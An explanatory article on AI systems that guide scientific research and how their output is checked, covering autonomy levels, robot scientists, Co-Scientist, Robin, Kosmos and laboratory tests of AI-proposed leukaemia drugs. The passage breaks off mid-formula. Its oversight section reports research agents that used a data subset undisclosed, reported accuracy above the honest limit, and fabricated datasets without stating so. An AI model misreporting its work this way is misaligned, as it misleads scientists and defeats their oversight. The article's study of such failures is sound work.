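# AI as a research collaborator in science: how AI systems guide experiments and how their work is checked

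## What does it mean for an AI system to guide research?

An AI research system is software that uses artificial intelligence models to carry out one or more stages of scientific research. Some systems only search the literature or analyse data that a scientist provides. Others propose a hypothesis, choose an experiment to test it, send commands to laboratory robots and draft the paper. An AI system guides research to the extent that its output determines the next step, such as which compound to test or whether to drop an idea.

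The ambition to build AI systems that guide research is much older than chatbots. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces it to DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program that inferred the structures of molecules from chemical measurements. Ross King led the team that built the first robot scientists and writes as an enthusiast, but he uses the word "scientist" strictly. He does not count software as a scientist because it makes useful predictions, or a language model because it writes a research paper.

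### The research cycle

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an existing medicine could also treat malaria, a kind of search called drug repurposing. The work follows a cycle of question, hypothesis, experimental design, execution, analysis, conclusion and publication, and a person or a machine could make the choices at each stage.

The question "can we treat malaria?" is too broad, so the laboratory must choose a specific target, such as an enzyme the parasite needs to grow. To choose one, a scientist weighs medical need against what the laboratory has the resources to measure. An AI system could rank candidate enzymes using published papers, but its ranking would have the same gaps as those papers.

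The hypothesis is that a particular drug blocks a particular enzyme. A person might think of it from a half-remembered conference talk, while software might score all 1,600 drugs in a collection and rank that one first.

Designing the experiment means choosing doses, repeats and controls. The most important choice is probably to run the same test on the human version of the enzyme, because without this control, a chemical that poisons everything would look like a cure. Later analysis cannot make up for omitting it.

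Execution is mostly labour, but it has its decisions too. One plate of samples dries out overnight. Does it count?

When the laboratory analyzes the results, the threshold for a "hit" and the rule for throwing away odd readings can determine whether there is a finding at all. If the laboratory tests 1,600 drugs and accepts a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm on each, about 80 will pass by luck even if none works.

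Drawing a conclusion means choosing how broad a claim to make. A careless writer can use the same measurement to support both "the drug blocks the enzyme" and the much broader claim that "the drug treats malaria." Publication determines what everyone else sees, including whether they learn about the drugs that failed.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that act on physical samples and separates six decisions, from bringing a sample to the instrument to confirming the claim. A laboratory can hand over any one of these decisions to a machine and keep the rest. The term "automated laboratory" could describe a lab where a scripted robot does all the pipetting while a person chooses every experiment, or one where an optimisation program chooses every experiment and a person does the pipetting.

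### Degrees of autonomy

King grades systems by how much people still have to do:

- **Level 0:** the software performs only the calculation or search that a person requests.
- **Level 1:** it completes one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset, and people interpret the result.
- **Level 2:** it links several tasks and may propose experiments, but people select, approve and carry information between the steps.
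- **Level 3:** it chooses experiments, runs them and learns from them, inside a question and a set of options that people fixed beforehand.
- **Level 4:** it sets its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, while people set the goals, resources, ethical limits and review points.
- **Level 5:** it finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods, with no human intervention in the discovery process.

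Level 3 describes a closed loop, in which each experiment's results determine the next experiment without a person choosing it. A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with an algorithm that chooses experiments this way. Lower levels usually have a human in the loop, a person who must choose, approve or correct at stated points.

These autonomy labels are only approximate. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with its own five-level scale, puts a program called The AI Scientist at L2 because people still decide whether to accept its results and are responsible for them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, put the same program at L4 of their scale because its results feed back into its next step. Both ratings are reasonable. When a second reader regraded ten systems for Ding and colleagues, using only abstracts, the two readers agreed on the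 autonomy level for only half of them. A high level also doesn't imply good science. King notes that a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work, while a Level 3 system may make an important discovery.

### Adam and Eve

Adam, whose main results were published in 2009, worked on baker's yeast. Biochemists knew that enzymes must drive certain reactions in yeast, but they did not know which genes encoded those enzymes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains how Adam looked for them. Its software held a logical model of yeast metabolism. To find a candidate gene, it identified genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for similar sequences. From the model, it then deduced how adding a particular nutrient should change the growth of a yeast strain lacking that gene. Robot arms and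 incubators tested these predictions, running up to a thousand experiments a day. Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of them.

Adam's record-keeping was as unusual as its robotics. *The Automation of Science*, which reported Adam's findings, links 6.6 million growth measurements to more than 10,000 units of research, each described in a formal logical language. A patient reader could trace a conclusion back to the hypothesis, the experiment and the raw measurement behind it.

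*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes Eve, a machine that applies the approach to drug screening. Eve tests part of a chemical library, retests the hits at several doses, fits a statistical model linking chemical structure to activity, and uses the model to pick what to test next. In one full run, it screened 4,800 compounds, then tested 96 selected compounds in each of three further rounds. People defined the problem, engineered the tests, and had to start some of the programs by hand. Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated as a cancer treatment, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. Eve found this through ordinary screening and retesting, without using the model to choose compounds.

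### Proposing, executing and validating

When Adam's results came out, the University of Cambridge (2009) announced that separate manual experiments had confirmed its hypotheses as "both novel and correct". In a more detailed account, Sparkes and colleagues report that manual experiments verified only three of the conclusions. Literature searches found support for six more, which suggests that those six were correct but not new. Adam had treated those genes as open questions because its database was incomplete.

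One conclusion was probably wrong. Adam proposed that a gene called YIL033C makes an enzyme named glutaminase, and tested the idea with 11 nutrients. The yeast behaved as predicted, and the statistics were excellent: the software told the growth curves apart with 92% accuracy, the second-best figure among all 20 hypotheses. But YIL033C also encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast contained no regulators of that kind, so the software could not consider the rival explanation. (The gene may do both jobs; there is some evidence for that.)

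Announcements tend to merge three achievements that were separate in this case. Proposing means coming up with a plausible, testable idea. Executing means carrying out the intended experiment properly. Validating means showing that the result is true, which requires ruling out other explanations and getting the same answer from fresh evidence. Adam proposed a reasonable idea and executed the experiment properly, but the claim still turned out not to hold. Xu and colleagues don't count a second measurement of the same prepared sample as fresh evidence, because it will reproduce any mistake in the preparation.

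An AI system that proposes a hypothesis can also get credit that belongs to the researchers who tested it. The Horizons magazine article *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* reports that Google's Co-Scientist, a system for generating research ideas, suggested how certain tailless viruses get into bacteria. Its explanation matched unpublished findings by Tiago Dias da Costa's team at Imperial College London. The proposal was impressive, but anyone could call it correct only because the team had already spent years on the experiments.

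### The ladder of biomedical evidence

In medicine, a result can be true at one level of testing but useless at the next. Williams and colleagues followed up TNP-470 with tests on the enzymes themselves, and found that inhibiting the parasite's version took a dose about a thousand times smaller than inhibiting the human one. This is strong evidence about the two enzymes, but it doesn't show whether the drug would clear parasites from a patient at a dose the patient could tolerate. To find that out, biomedical researchers work through a rough sequence of stages.

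| Rung | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | Which of very many compounds deserve a test, including ones nobody has made yet | Whether the effect happens in any real cell |
| Cells in a dish (*in vitro*, outside a living body) | The compound does something to living cells | Whether the cells that matter in the disease respond the same way |
| Organoids (small clusters of human cells grown to imitate part of an organ) and similar tissue models | The effect appears in more realistic human tissue | How a whole body absorbs, breaks down and reacts to the drug |
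| Animals | The drug works in a whole body, with side effects on view | Whether people, often older and sicker than laboratory animals, respond alike |
| Human trials | Patients do better than comparable patients without the drug | Other patients, other doses, rare or late harms |

Hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug that many people hoped would treat COVID-19, passed an early laboratory test but failed at later stages of testing. Funnell, Dowling and colleagues (2020) describe the results in *Emerging preclinical evidence does not support broad use of hydroxychloroquine*. The drug and its close relative chloroquine stopped the virus in Vero cells, a standard laboratory line from monkey kidney. Chloroquine then showed no significant effect in chips lined with human airway cells, and hydroxychloroquine showed none in human airway tissue. Hydroxychloroquine also failed in hamsters and in two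 species of macaque, and the British RECOVERY trial found no clinical benefit in patients. The US Food and Drug Administration granted emergency authorisation in March 2020 and withdrew it in June.

The Vero experiments were done correctly. *Why Certain Repurposed Drugs Are Unlikely to Be Effective Antivirals* gives the likely reason hydroxychloroquine worked in Vero cells but not in human lung cells. In Vero cells the virus mostly enters through acidic compartments, which the drug makes less acidic, while in human lung cells it mainly takes another route. An AI research system that proposed hydroxychloroquine and tested it in Vero cells would have gotten a positive result, and repeating the test would only have made everyone more confident in it.

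Many candidate therapies are also lost between animal studies and use in people. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) followed therapies for at least ten years after their first animal study. Half reached some human study, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% won regulatory approval. Yet they also found 86% concordance between positive results in animal and clinical studies. Both figures can hold partly because the 86% covers only therapies that someone thought worth trying in people, and partly because, as *The 5% Problem* stresses, drugs miss approval for lack of money or because of manufacturing trouble as well as for lack of effect. The 5% figure is therefore a poor measure of how badly animal studies mislead, but it is a good reason not to assume that a drug that works in mice is close to becoming a medicine.

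### From logic to language models

Adam could reason only about what its model of yeast contained. Starting in 2023, researchers built systems on language models, which do not have this limit. A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and follow instructions, but on its own it produces only text.

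An agent is a language model that can take actions and use the results to choose its next step. In the malaria example, it might search for papers on the enzyme, read them, write code to compare candidate drugs, notice an error, fix it and then order a test. A multi-agent system divides such work among several agents. For example, one proposes drugs, another criticises the proposals and a third ranks those that remain. The agents often run on the same underlying model, so a critic may miss the same errors as the agent it criticises.

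In chemistry, the early systems Coscientist and ChemCrow gave language models access to specialist tools. In 2024, The AI Scientist took machine-learning projects from idea to finished manuscript. Google's Co-Scientist (unrelated to Coscientist) and Robin applied the approach to biomedical hypotheses.

Newer systems are broader in scope than Adam and Eve, but their records are often less complete. Ding and colleagues call the work of Adam and Eve auditable by design, since the machines routinely logged their hypotheses and the origins of their data. Among 24 more recent systems, nearly all from the language-model era and most of them computational, 20 had released their code, but only 9 had released the random seeds or step-by-step traces needed to reproduce a run. Code alone shows what a system could have done, so checking what it did requires an audit trail, the stored record of prompts,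 data, decisions and discarded attempts.

### The oversight problem

In the malaria laboratory, one system could pick the drug, discard the dried-out plate, set the threshold for a hit and write the summary that a scientist reads and approves. A human is formally in the loop, but the system has chosen the data, the analysis and the wording by which the scientist judges its claim. This is the oversight problem, and it can arise without anyone having bad intentions.

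Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found AI systems doing machine-learning research without fully reporting their methods. They gave two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented classification task and secretly corrupted 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, which limited the accuracy an honest method could expect. In one run with a 70% limit, Agent Laboratory reported 71%. Its code showed that it had used only a subset of the data. It had not looked at the answers, but the finished paper did not mention the subset. In other runs the systems made up datasets, in one case to save time according to the logs, and the papers sometimes did not disclose this.

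Newer models may well take fewer such shortcuts, and the possible shortcuts are different in a wet lab, which handles physical samples. In either case, a paper that omits a shortcut looks to the reader just like one that had none to report. Luo and colleagues measured this by asking a language model to tell flawed projects from sound ones. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

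## How do AI systems generate hypotheses and choose experiments?

An AI research system has to generate hypotheses and then decide which to test. A language model can write a hundred plausible hypotheses about malaria in an hour, but a laboratory might need years to test them all. The method of choosing hypotheses therefore matters at least as much as the method of generating them. In some systems a language model chooses, and in others a statistical formula or a person does. Logs and code are most useful to a scientist who knows how the system makes its choices.

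### Co-Scientist and its tournament of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia, and produces ranked hypotheses and a research proposal. It runs no experiments itself. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of agents that all use Gemini, Google's language model. A supervisor agent splits the goal into tasks and hands them to the other agents, which can work in parallel:

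1. The generation agent takes the goal and the relevant literature and writes a first set of hypotheses. A proximity agent groups similar ones, so that the pool doesn't fill up with forty versions of one idea.
2. The reflection agent takes each hypothesis and writes a review of its correctness, quality and novelty, as a peer reviewer would.
3. The ranking agent takes hypotheses in pairs, simulates a scientific debate between them and picks a winner. The output is a rating for every hypothesis.
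4. The evolution agent takes the top-rated hypotheses and refines or combines them. The new versions enter the tournament too.
5. The meta-review agent takes the reviews and debates, looks for lessons that the other agents can use in the next round, and writes the final proposal.

Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases. The scientist writes the goal at the start. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the 2026 *Nature* paper on the system, the scientist can also add constraints, give feedback or suggest new directions along the way. Once the system delivers its proposal, people decide what to test and run the experiments. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both say a scientist would always be involved. That is true of the laboratory work, since neither system can physically carry out experiments,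 but a scientist could leave all five steps above to the software.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, roughly the share of matches that idea A should win against idea B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose two leukaemia ideas, A and B, are both rated 1200. The exponent is zero and 10^0 is 1, so each idea has an expected score of 1/2, or an even chance of winning. The judge compares them and picks A. A's rating rises in proportion to the difference between its actual score of 1 and its expected score of 0.5. With a step size of 32, a common choice in chess, the change is 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, which takes A to 1216 and B to 1184. If they meet again, A's expected score is about 0.55, so it would gain only 14.5 points for a win but lose 17.5 for a defeat.

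Co-Scientist rates ideas through head-to-head matches, as in chess, but a language model decides which idea wins. An idea rated 400 points above its rival has an expected score of 10/11, meaning the model is expected to prefer it about 91% of the time, not that a proposed drug has a 91% chance of working. If the model tends to favour detailed mechanisms or famous genes, the ratings will reflect that tendency, and the evolution agent will build the next generation of ideas from the winners. Ratings are also relative, so a bad idea can rank first if the others are worse.

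The *Nature* paper's abstract reports that, in automated evaluations, hypothesis quality kept improving as Co-Scientist used more computing. This could mean that the hypotheses were getting better, or only that the system was getting better at producing what the automated evaluator scored highly. Laboratory tests can distinguish between these explanations, and some of Co-Scientist's leukaemia suggestions did show effects in cells.

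A tournament can still be useful with an imperfect judge. Comparing two ideas is probably easier than scoring each one out of ten, and repeated comparisons average out some of the judge's random errors. Even a ranking that only identified the worst half of the ideas would save a laboratory a lot of money.

### Robin: from a disease to a drug and back again

Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle. Two agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

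| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a mechanism and an assay (a laboratory test) | The name of the disease | Ten possible disease mechanisms, each with an assay, in ranked order | Supply the name |
| Choose drugs | The top-ranked assay and about 400 papers | 30 candidates, each with a report on its merits and drawbacks, in ranked order | Select the top five |
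| Run the assay | The five candidates | Raw measurements from cells | All the laboratory work |
| Analyse the data | The measurements and a prompt naming the type of analysis | An estimate of each drug's effect, with plots and statistics | Upload the data and write the prompt |
| Start a second round | The results so far | A follow-up experiment and a new list of drugs | Run the follow-up, test ten of the new drugs, decide when to stop |

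The top-ranked mechanism concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more, and one of its first candidates was the compound Y-27632. The team traced that suggestion to a single paper in Robin's literature search, which showed that Y-27632 improved swallowing in sluggish cells from human donors. Robin had connected the compound's known effect to a disease it might help treat. Drug repurposing often relies on such connections, and software that can read hundreds of papers has an obvious advantage in finding them.

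Robin also uses a language model to judge ideas, but it ranks them with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model instead of Elo. Each idea gets a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. This formula is equivalent to Elo's, but Elo adjusts ratings after every match, while Robin fits all the strengths at once, so the order of the matches has no effect. For ten mechanisms, Robin compares all 45 possible pairs. Thirty drugs would make 435 pairs, so it compares a random 300.

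Ghareeb and colleagues checked this judge against human experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what random picking would give. This overlap is partly by design, because the team used expert comparisons to write the judge's instructions. When shown the same pair again, the judge chose the same winner 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, though it could still be consistently choosing the wrong one. The test shows that the software can imitate an expert's first sift of a list, which is useful even though experts' favourites often fail too.

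Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This overstates Robin's role. Robin suggested giving the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, which is close to what the cells swallow in the eye, but the team used fluorescent beads because those were available. Finch also relied heavily on prompts written by specialists to produce reliable analyses. The developers noticed that Robin's agents almost always called their tools in the same order, so they replaced the version that let the agents choose the order with a script that now fixes it.

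Finch's analysis of the data determines what Robin proposes next. A language model may analyse the same measurements differently each time, so Robin can launch ten separate Finch analyses and look for conclusions they share. This filters out random errors but not a mistake that all ten make. In the second round, Finch calculated that the glaucoma drug ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis put the increase at 1.75-fold. Both found an increase, but a laboratory would want to know which figure is right before deciding how much to spend on the drug.

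### Kosmos and its shared memory

Robin passes only limited information between its agents. That is manageable with three agents and two rounds, but a longer investigation needs a way to keep track of earlier findings. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to address this problem. The system comes from Edison Scientific, whose team overlaps with Robin's.

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds a summary of each result to a structured "world model", which it uses to propose the next cycle's tasks. The world model works rather like a shared laboratory notebook that every task can draw on and add to. In robotics, the term usually means a simulation that predicts what will happen after an action.

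A Kosmos run can last 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data-analysis runs and 36 literature runs, which together execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports, citing a paper or the notebook containing the analysis for every statement. The scientist then returns and has a lot to read. In a sample of the reports, expert evaluators judged about four in five statements accurate.

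In one run, Kosmos developed a hypothesis from the data it was given. The data were measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which the experimenters had cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. Kosmos was asked to find changes in metabolism that might explain the protection. The largest changes involved nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The raw materials for nucleotides had decreased while the finished products had increased, which suggested that the cells were recycling old parts. Kosmos searched the literature and found that such recycling saves energy in cold or oxygen-starved tissue. It then tested a rival explanation, that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch, and found no strong correlation to support it.

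This reasoning is sensible, and it closely matched the conclusion of scientists whose work was unpublished at the time, but its last step is weak. The dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and ruling out new production would require measuring how fast the cells were making it. Mitchener and colleagues point this out themselves. A scientist with a laboratory could have taken that measurement. Kosmos can choose its next analysis but not its next experiment, so the dataset limits what it can find out, however many cycles it runs.

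### Bayesian optimisation: which recipe next?

Self-driving laboratories often have a narrower task. People have already chosen the question, such as which mixture of ingredients gives the brightest dye, and the laboratory has to find a good answer in as few experiments as possible. A common method for this is Bayesian optimisation, which does not require a language model.

People first choose the property to measure, the settings that the robot may vary and the safe limits for each. The laboratory then tests a few recipes. A statistical model uses these results to predict a mean and a spread for every untried recipe. The mean is the model's best estimate of the result, and the spread is how far off that estimate might be. The spread is usually small near recipes that the laboratory has tested and large in unexplored regions. A formula combines the two numbers into a score, the robot makes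 the recipe with the highest score, and the new result goes back into the model.

One popular formula is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting every failure to beat it as zero. If the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve:

expected improvement = (mean − best) × Φ(z) + spread × φ(z), where z = (mean − best) / spread

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

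Suppose the best dye so far scores 10. Recipe A has a mean of 10.5 and a spread of 0.5, so z is 1 and the expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.841 + 0.5 × 0.242, or about 0.54. Recipe B has a mean of 9.5 and a spread of 2, so z is −0.25 and the expected improvement is −0.5 × 0.401 + 2 × 0.387, or about 0.57. The laboratory tries B first, even though the model's mean prediction for B is below the current best score.

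The robot tests B first because B's possible gains are larger, even though A is more likely to beat the current best score of 10. A has an 84% chance of beating 10, but would beat it by only about 0.6 on average when it does. B has a 40% chance, and would beat it by about 1.4 on average when it does. If B scores 9, little is lost, because the best score is still 10 and the robot will probably test A next. If B scores 12, A's expected improvement falls almost to zero (unless the new result also changes the prediction for A), and the robot moves on to B's neighbours.

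A good choice depends on the model estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If the model had put B's spread at 1.8 rather than 2, B's score would have dropped to about 0.50 and the laboratory would have tried A first. An overconfident model keeps the laboratory close to recipes it already knows, while an underconfident one makes it explore unfamiliar recipes too widely.

People also decide much of the outcome before the loop begins. *Automating the practice of science* diagrams three closed-loop systems, including Adam, and each diagram has a box for the knowledge and processes that human researchers supplied. For the dye, that box would contain the ingredients, the limits and the definition of success. The optimiser can't suggest an ingredient that nobody loaded. If people define success only as brightness, it may well find a bright dye that fades within an hour.

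### Fixed targets and open questions

Bayesian optimisation learns quickly because every experiment measures the outcome people care about. Open-ended research rarely has such a measurement. No instrument can measure whether "make the cells swallow more debris" is a good approach to treating blindness, and the answer might come from a clinical trial ten years later.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics and program search on one side and biomedicine on the other. In mathematics and program search, software can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, so a system can generate enormous numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Co-Scientist uses its tournament to produce an inexpensive score in place of a software check, but the score is weak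 because the research questions are open-ended.

The two approaches also fail in different ways. An optimiser can find an excellent answer to a badly chosen question, whereas the risk with a hypothesis generator is that nobody can answer the fascinating questions it produces. It would make sense for the malaria laboratory to use a language model to suggest which parasite enzyme to attack, and an optimiser to adjust a drug's chemistry once there is a reliable test to score it.

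Researchers may also want to find out which of several explanations is true, rather than which experiment gives the highest reading. The original Robot Scientist, Adam's precursor, worked on this problem. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* describes one rule, which is to choose the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses.

Suppose eight genes are equally likely to encode a missing enzyme, and the laboratory can test whether a yeast strain grows on a certain nutrient. In one experiment, four of the hypotheses predict growth and four predict none, so either result eliminates four. In another, only one hypothesis predicts growth, so there is a one-in-eight chance of eliminating seven hypotheses and a seven-in-eight chance of eliminating one. This second experiment eliminates 1.75 hypotheses on average, so the first is better unless it costs much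 more. The Robot Scientist took cost into account, and *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) notes that the robot's choices significantly outperformed random ones.

This rule requires a complete list of hypotheses, each with a definite prediction for every experiment. Adam's logical model of yeast could supply such predictions. Language models tend to write vaguer hypotheses, such as "this pathway may contribute to resistance", which are compatible with almost any result.

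### Logic for the rules, language for the tests

A team led by Ross King, mostly at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has tried to combine the precision of the older approach with the flexibility of the newer one. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for yeast that uses logic and statistics, rather than a language model, to generate hypotheses.

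The system starts with about 60,000 facts from public databases, such as which chemicals a yeast strain becomes sensitive to when it lacks a particular gene. It uses inductive logic programming to find patterns in these facts and write each one as an explicit rule, which produced 735 rules. A regression model then links the rules to measurements of amino acids inside thousands of yeast strains. Every link with a non-zero weight counts as a hypothesis, which gave 1,933 hypotheses covering 16 amino acids.

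One rule covered strains that grow poorly in lithium chloride. The regression linked this rule to low levels of the amino acid arginine, so the testable hypothesis was that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium. Among such hypotheses, the software picks the one with the highest weight for a given amino acid. As a control, it picks another amino acid that the regression gave zero weight for that rule. If the control has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to arginine.

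Only now do the language models come in, as three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The first agent takes the hypothesis, some background and a list of the laboratory's constraints, and writes several versions of an experimental plan.
2. The second picks the best plan, judging its safety, its relevance to yeast and whether it sticks to the information given.
3. A person checks the chosen plan for safety.
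4. The third agent converts the plan into a structured file that the laboratory's software can read. Automatic checks compare the file with the original hypothesis, and if it fails, the agent tries again up to three times.

The system can use the results of an experiment to generate a new hypothesis. In one case, it fitted a regression to data from yeast under formic-acid stress, ranked the chemicals in the cells by how well they predicted growth, and selected the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. The system can also determine that an experiment is unnecessary. After generating the hypothesis that the amino acid proline makes yeast more vulnerable to formic acid, it searched its own records and found that proline had served as a control in an earlier formic-acid experiment. The data from that experiment didn't support the hypothesis, so the laboratory could give it lower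 priority.

Explicit rules make it easier to see where a hypothesis depends on a guess, and harder to explain away a failed prediction. Lithium-sensitive yeast strains contain little arginine, but this correlation doesn't show that feeding yeast arginine will protect it from lithium. The system therefore tests two claims separately, that the supplement raises the arginine level inside the cell and that the higher level changes resistance. With lithium, arginine did build up in the cells but resistance hardly changed, so the second claim failed.

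The rules can only combine kinds of fact that are already in the databases, and the regression assumes that effects are linear. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the hypotheses simple. When they tried more complicated ones that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes reversed the direction of an effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. The team also acknowledges that conventional software could have replaced the language models in some steps, but it would have taken longer to develop.

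### Steering by choosing hypotheses

In the Chalmers system, people set the scope and check safety, and in Kosmos they provide the objective and read the reports. Neither makes much use of a scientist's judgement about which result is worth following up. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) centres its design on that decision, which it calls hypothesis steering.

DiscoveryAgent works in rounds and investigates one hypothesis in each. A director agent sends queries to other agents that write code, analyse data or search the literature, and uses each answer to choose the next query. A review agent criticises the work from time to time. At the end of the round, the system adds the findings to a written memory report and removes repetition. Another agent reads that report and suggests hypotheses for the next round.

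The system then waits for the scientist, who can pick one of the suggestions, edit it, ask for new ones or write a different hypothesis. Before choosing, the scientist can question an audit agent that has access to the full record, for example to ask why the system ran an analysis or which data support a claim. Once the scientist has chosen, the next round runs without supervision. The system also has an autonomous mode, in which it pursues its own suggestion.

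In one project, an astrophysicist guided DiscoveryAgent through 16 rounds of work to find a way to identify nearby galaxies from survey images. Several sophisticated methods failed. By the sixth round, a small neural network using only five measurements of brightness and colour was outperforming models that also used the images. The astrophysicist and the system spent three rounds investigating this result. In the ninth round, the system introduced a design that combined the measurements with the images, which became the basis for the final models.

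Queen and colleagues justify letting scientists steer the system partly by pointing to known weaknesses of language models. Earlier studies they cite found that model-written ideas at first seem more novel than human ones but are less feasible, and that they lose some of their novelty once someone carries them out. The studies also found that the ideas resemble one another when a model generates many. A scientist who only chooses from the system's suggestions would end up with hypotheses that have these weaknesses, so the freedom to write a new one is probably the most valuable part of the design, though it is also the part a tired scientist is most likely to skip.

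They also compared a run steered by a machine-learning scientist with an autonomous one. The task was to predict how changes to a protein's sequence affect its function, and they scored the predictions against 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The scientist directed the steered run towards learning the effects of mutations directly from such measurements, while the autonomous run blended the scores of existing models. The steered run's median correlation with the measurements was 0.551, against 0.531 for the autonomous run, and it did better on 134 of the 217 sets.

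This gain is small but statistically significant across the 217 sets. However, the result shows only that one finished model beats another. A second autonomous run might also have found the better approach, so showing that steering usually helps would require several scientists to steer several runs each. Protein prediction also has a fixed score, while Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent mainly for open-ended questions, where a scientist's judgement may be worth much more but is also much harder to measure.

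## What happened when AI-proposed hypotheses were tested in the laboratory?

Several teams have tested AI proposals in experiments with a clear outcome, such as whether a drug kills leukaemia cells in a dish, and most found something that worked. To judge how much credit the AI system deserves, a reader needs to know how many candidates the team tested, who picked them, and how often candidates from another source would have passed the same test. The last figure is usually missing.

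### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Google's team asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system worked from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. The team showed its 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who chose five to test, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse. The laboratory tests used four leukaemia cell lines and a non-leukaemia line, TK6, as a control.

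Three of the five drugs (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The usual measure of potency is the IC50, the concentration at which a drug has half its maximum effect, so a more potent drug has a lower IC50. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in the leukaemia lines other than NOMO-1, and a much higher one in the control line. The team reports no similar effect for dimethyl fumarate or pravastatin. Pravastatin and cerivastatin are both statins, so choosing the right class of drug was not enough to find one that worked.

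Whether three out of five is a good result depends on how many of the 2,300 drugs would have passed, which the team did not measure. Five random picks would include three or more successes less than 1% of the time if one in ten drugs would pass, and 16% of the time if three in ten would. The pass rate among plausible candidates is probably well above the rate for the whole list, because the oncologists chose drugs that act on leukaemia biology. The team describes the three successful drugs as candidates with existing evidence.

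Binimetinib had already been in a clinical trial for this leukaemia, where it showed limited efficacy on its own in heavily pretreated patients with certain mutations. The team replies that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as a first treatment for patients whose tumours nobody has profiled. That distinction is reasonable, but killing cells in a dish does not test it. When the team later asked Co-Scientist for a detailed clinical analysis of binimetinib, it instead recommended the drug for frail, heavily pretreated patients, because the drug avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines. Those patients are similar to the ones in the earlier trial.

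In a second, harder experiment, the system had to list drugs with no previous laboratory evidence that they worked against this leukaemia, and it had to do so without expert feedback. Experts then chose three candidates from the list, and one of them worked. That drug, KIRA6, blocks an enzyme called IRE1α.

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
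| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

The team emphasises the 18-fold gap in potency between KG-1a and the healthy-type control cells. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, however, KIRA6 was less potent than in the control cells, so a dose strong enough to kill half of those leukaemia cells would probably do more damage to the control cells. The team suggests that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This is plausible but relies heavily on a single cell line, and the obvious next step would be to test several more lines of the same type.

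The test may also have been unfair to the two drugs that failed, nanvuranlat and leflunomide. The team reports that they had limited effect on MOLM-13, which was also the cell line where KIRA6 did worst. Other researchers had already explored IRE1α in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, according to Co-Scientist's own review, which rated the idea as moderately novel.

Finally, the team tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. Two drugs are synergistic if they achieve more together than their separate effects would predict. For pairs, the team measured this with the combination index:

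combination index = (dose of A in the mixture / dose of A needed alone) + (dose of B in the mixture / dose of B needed alone)

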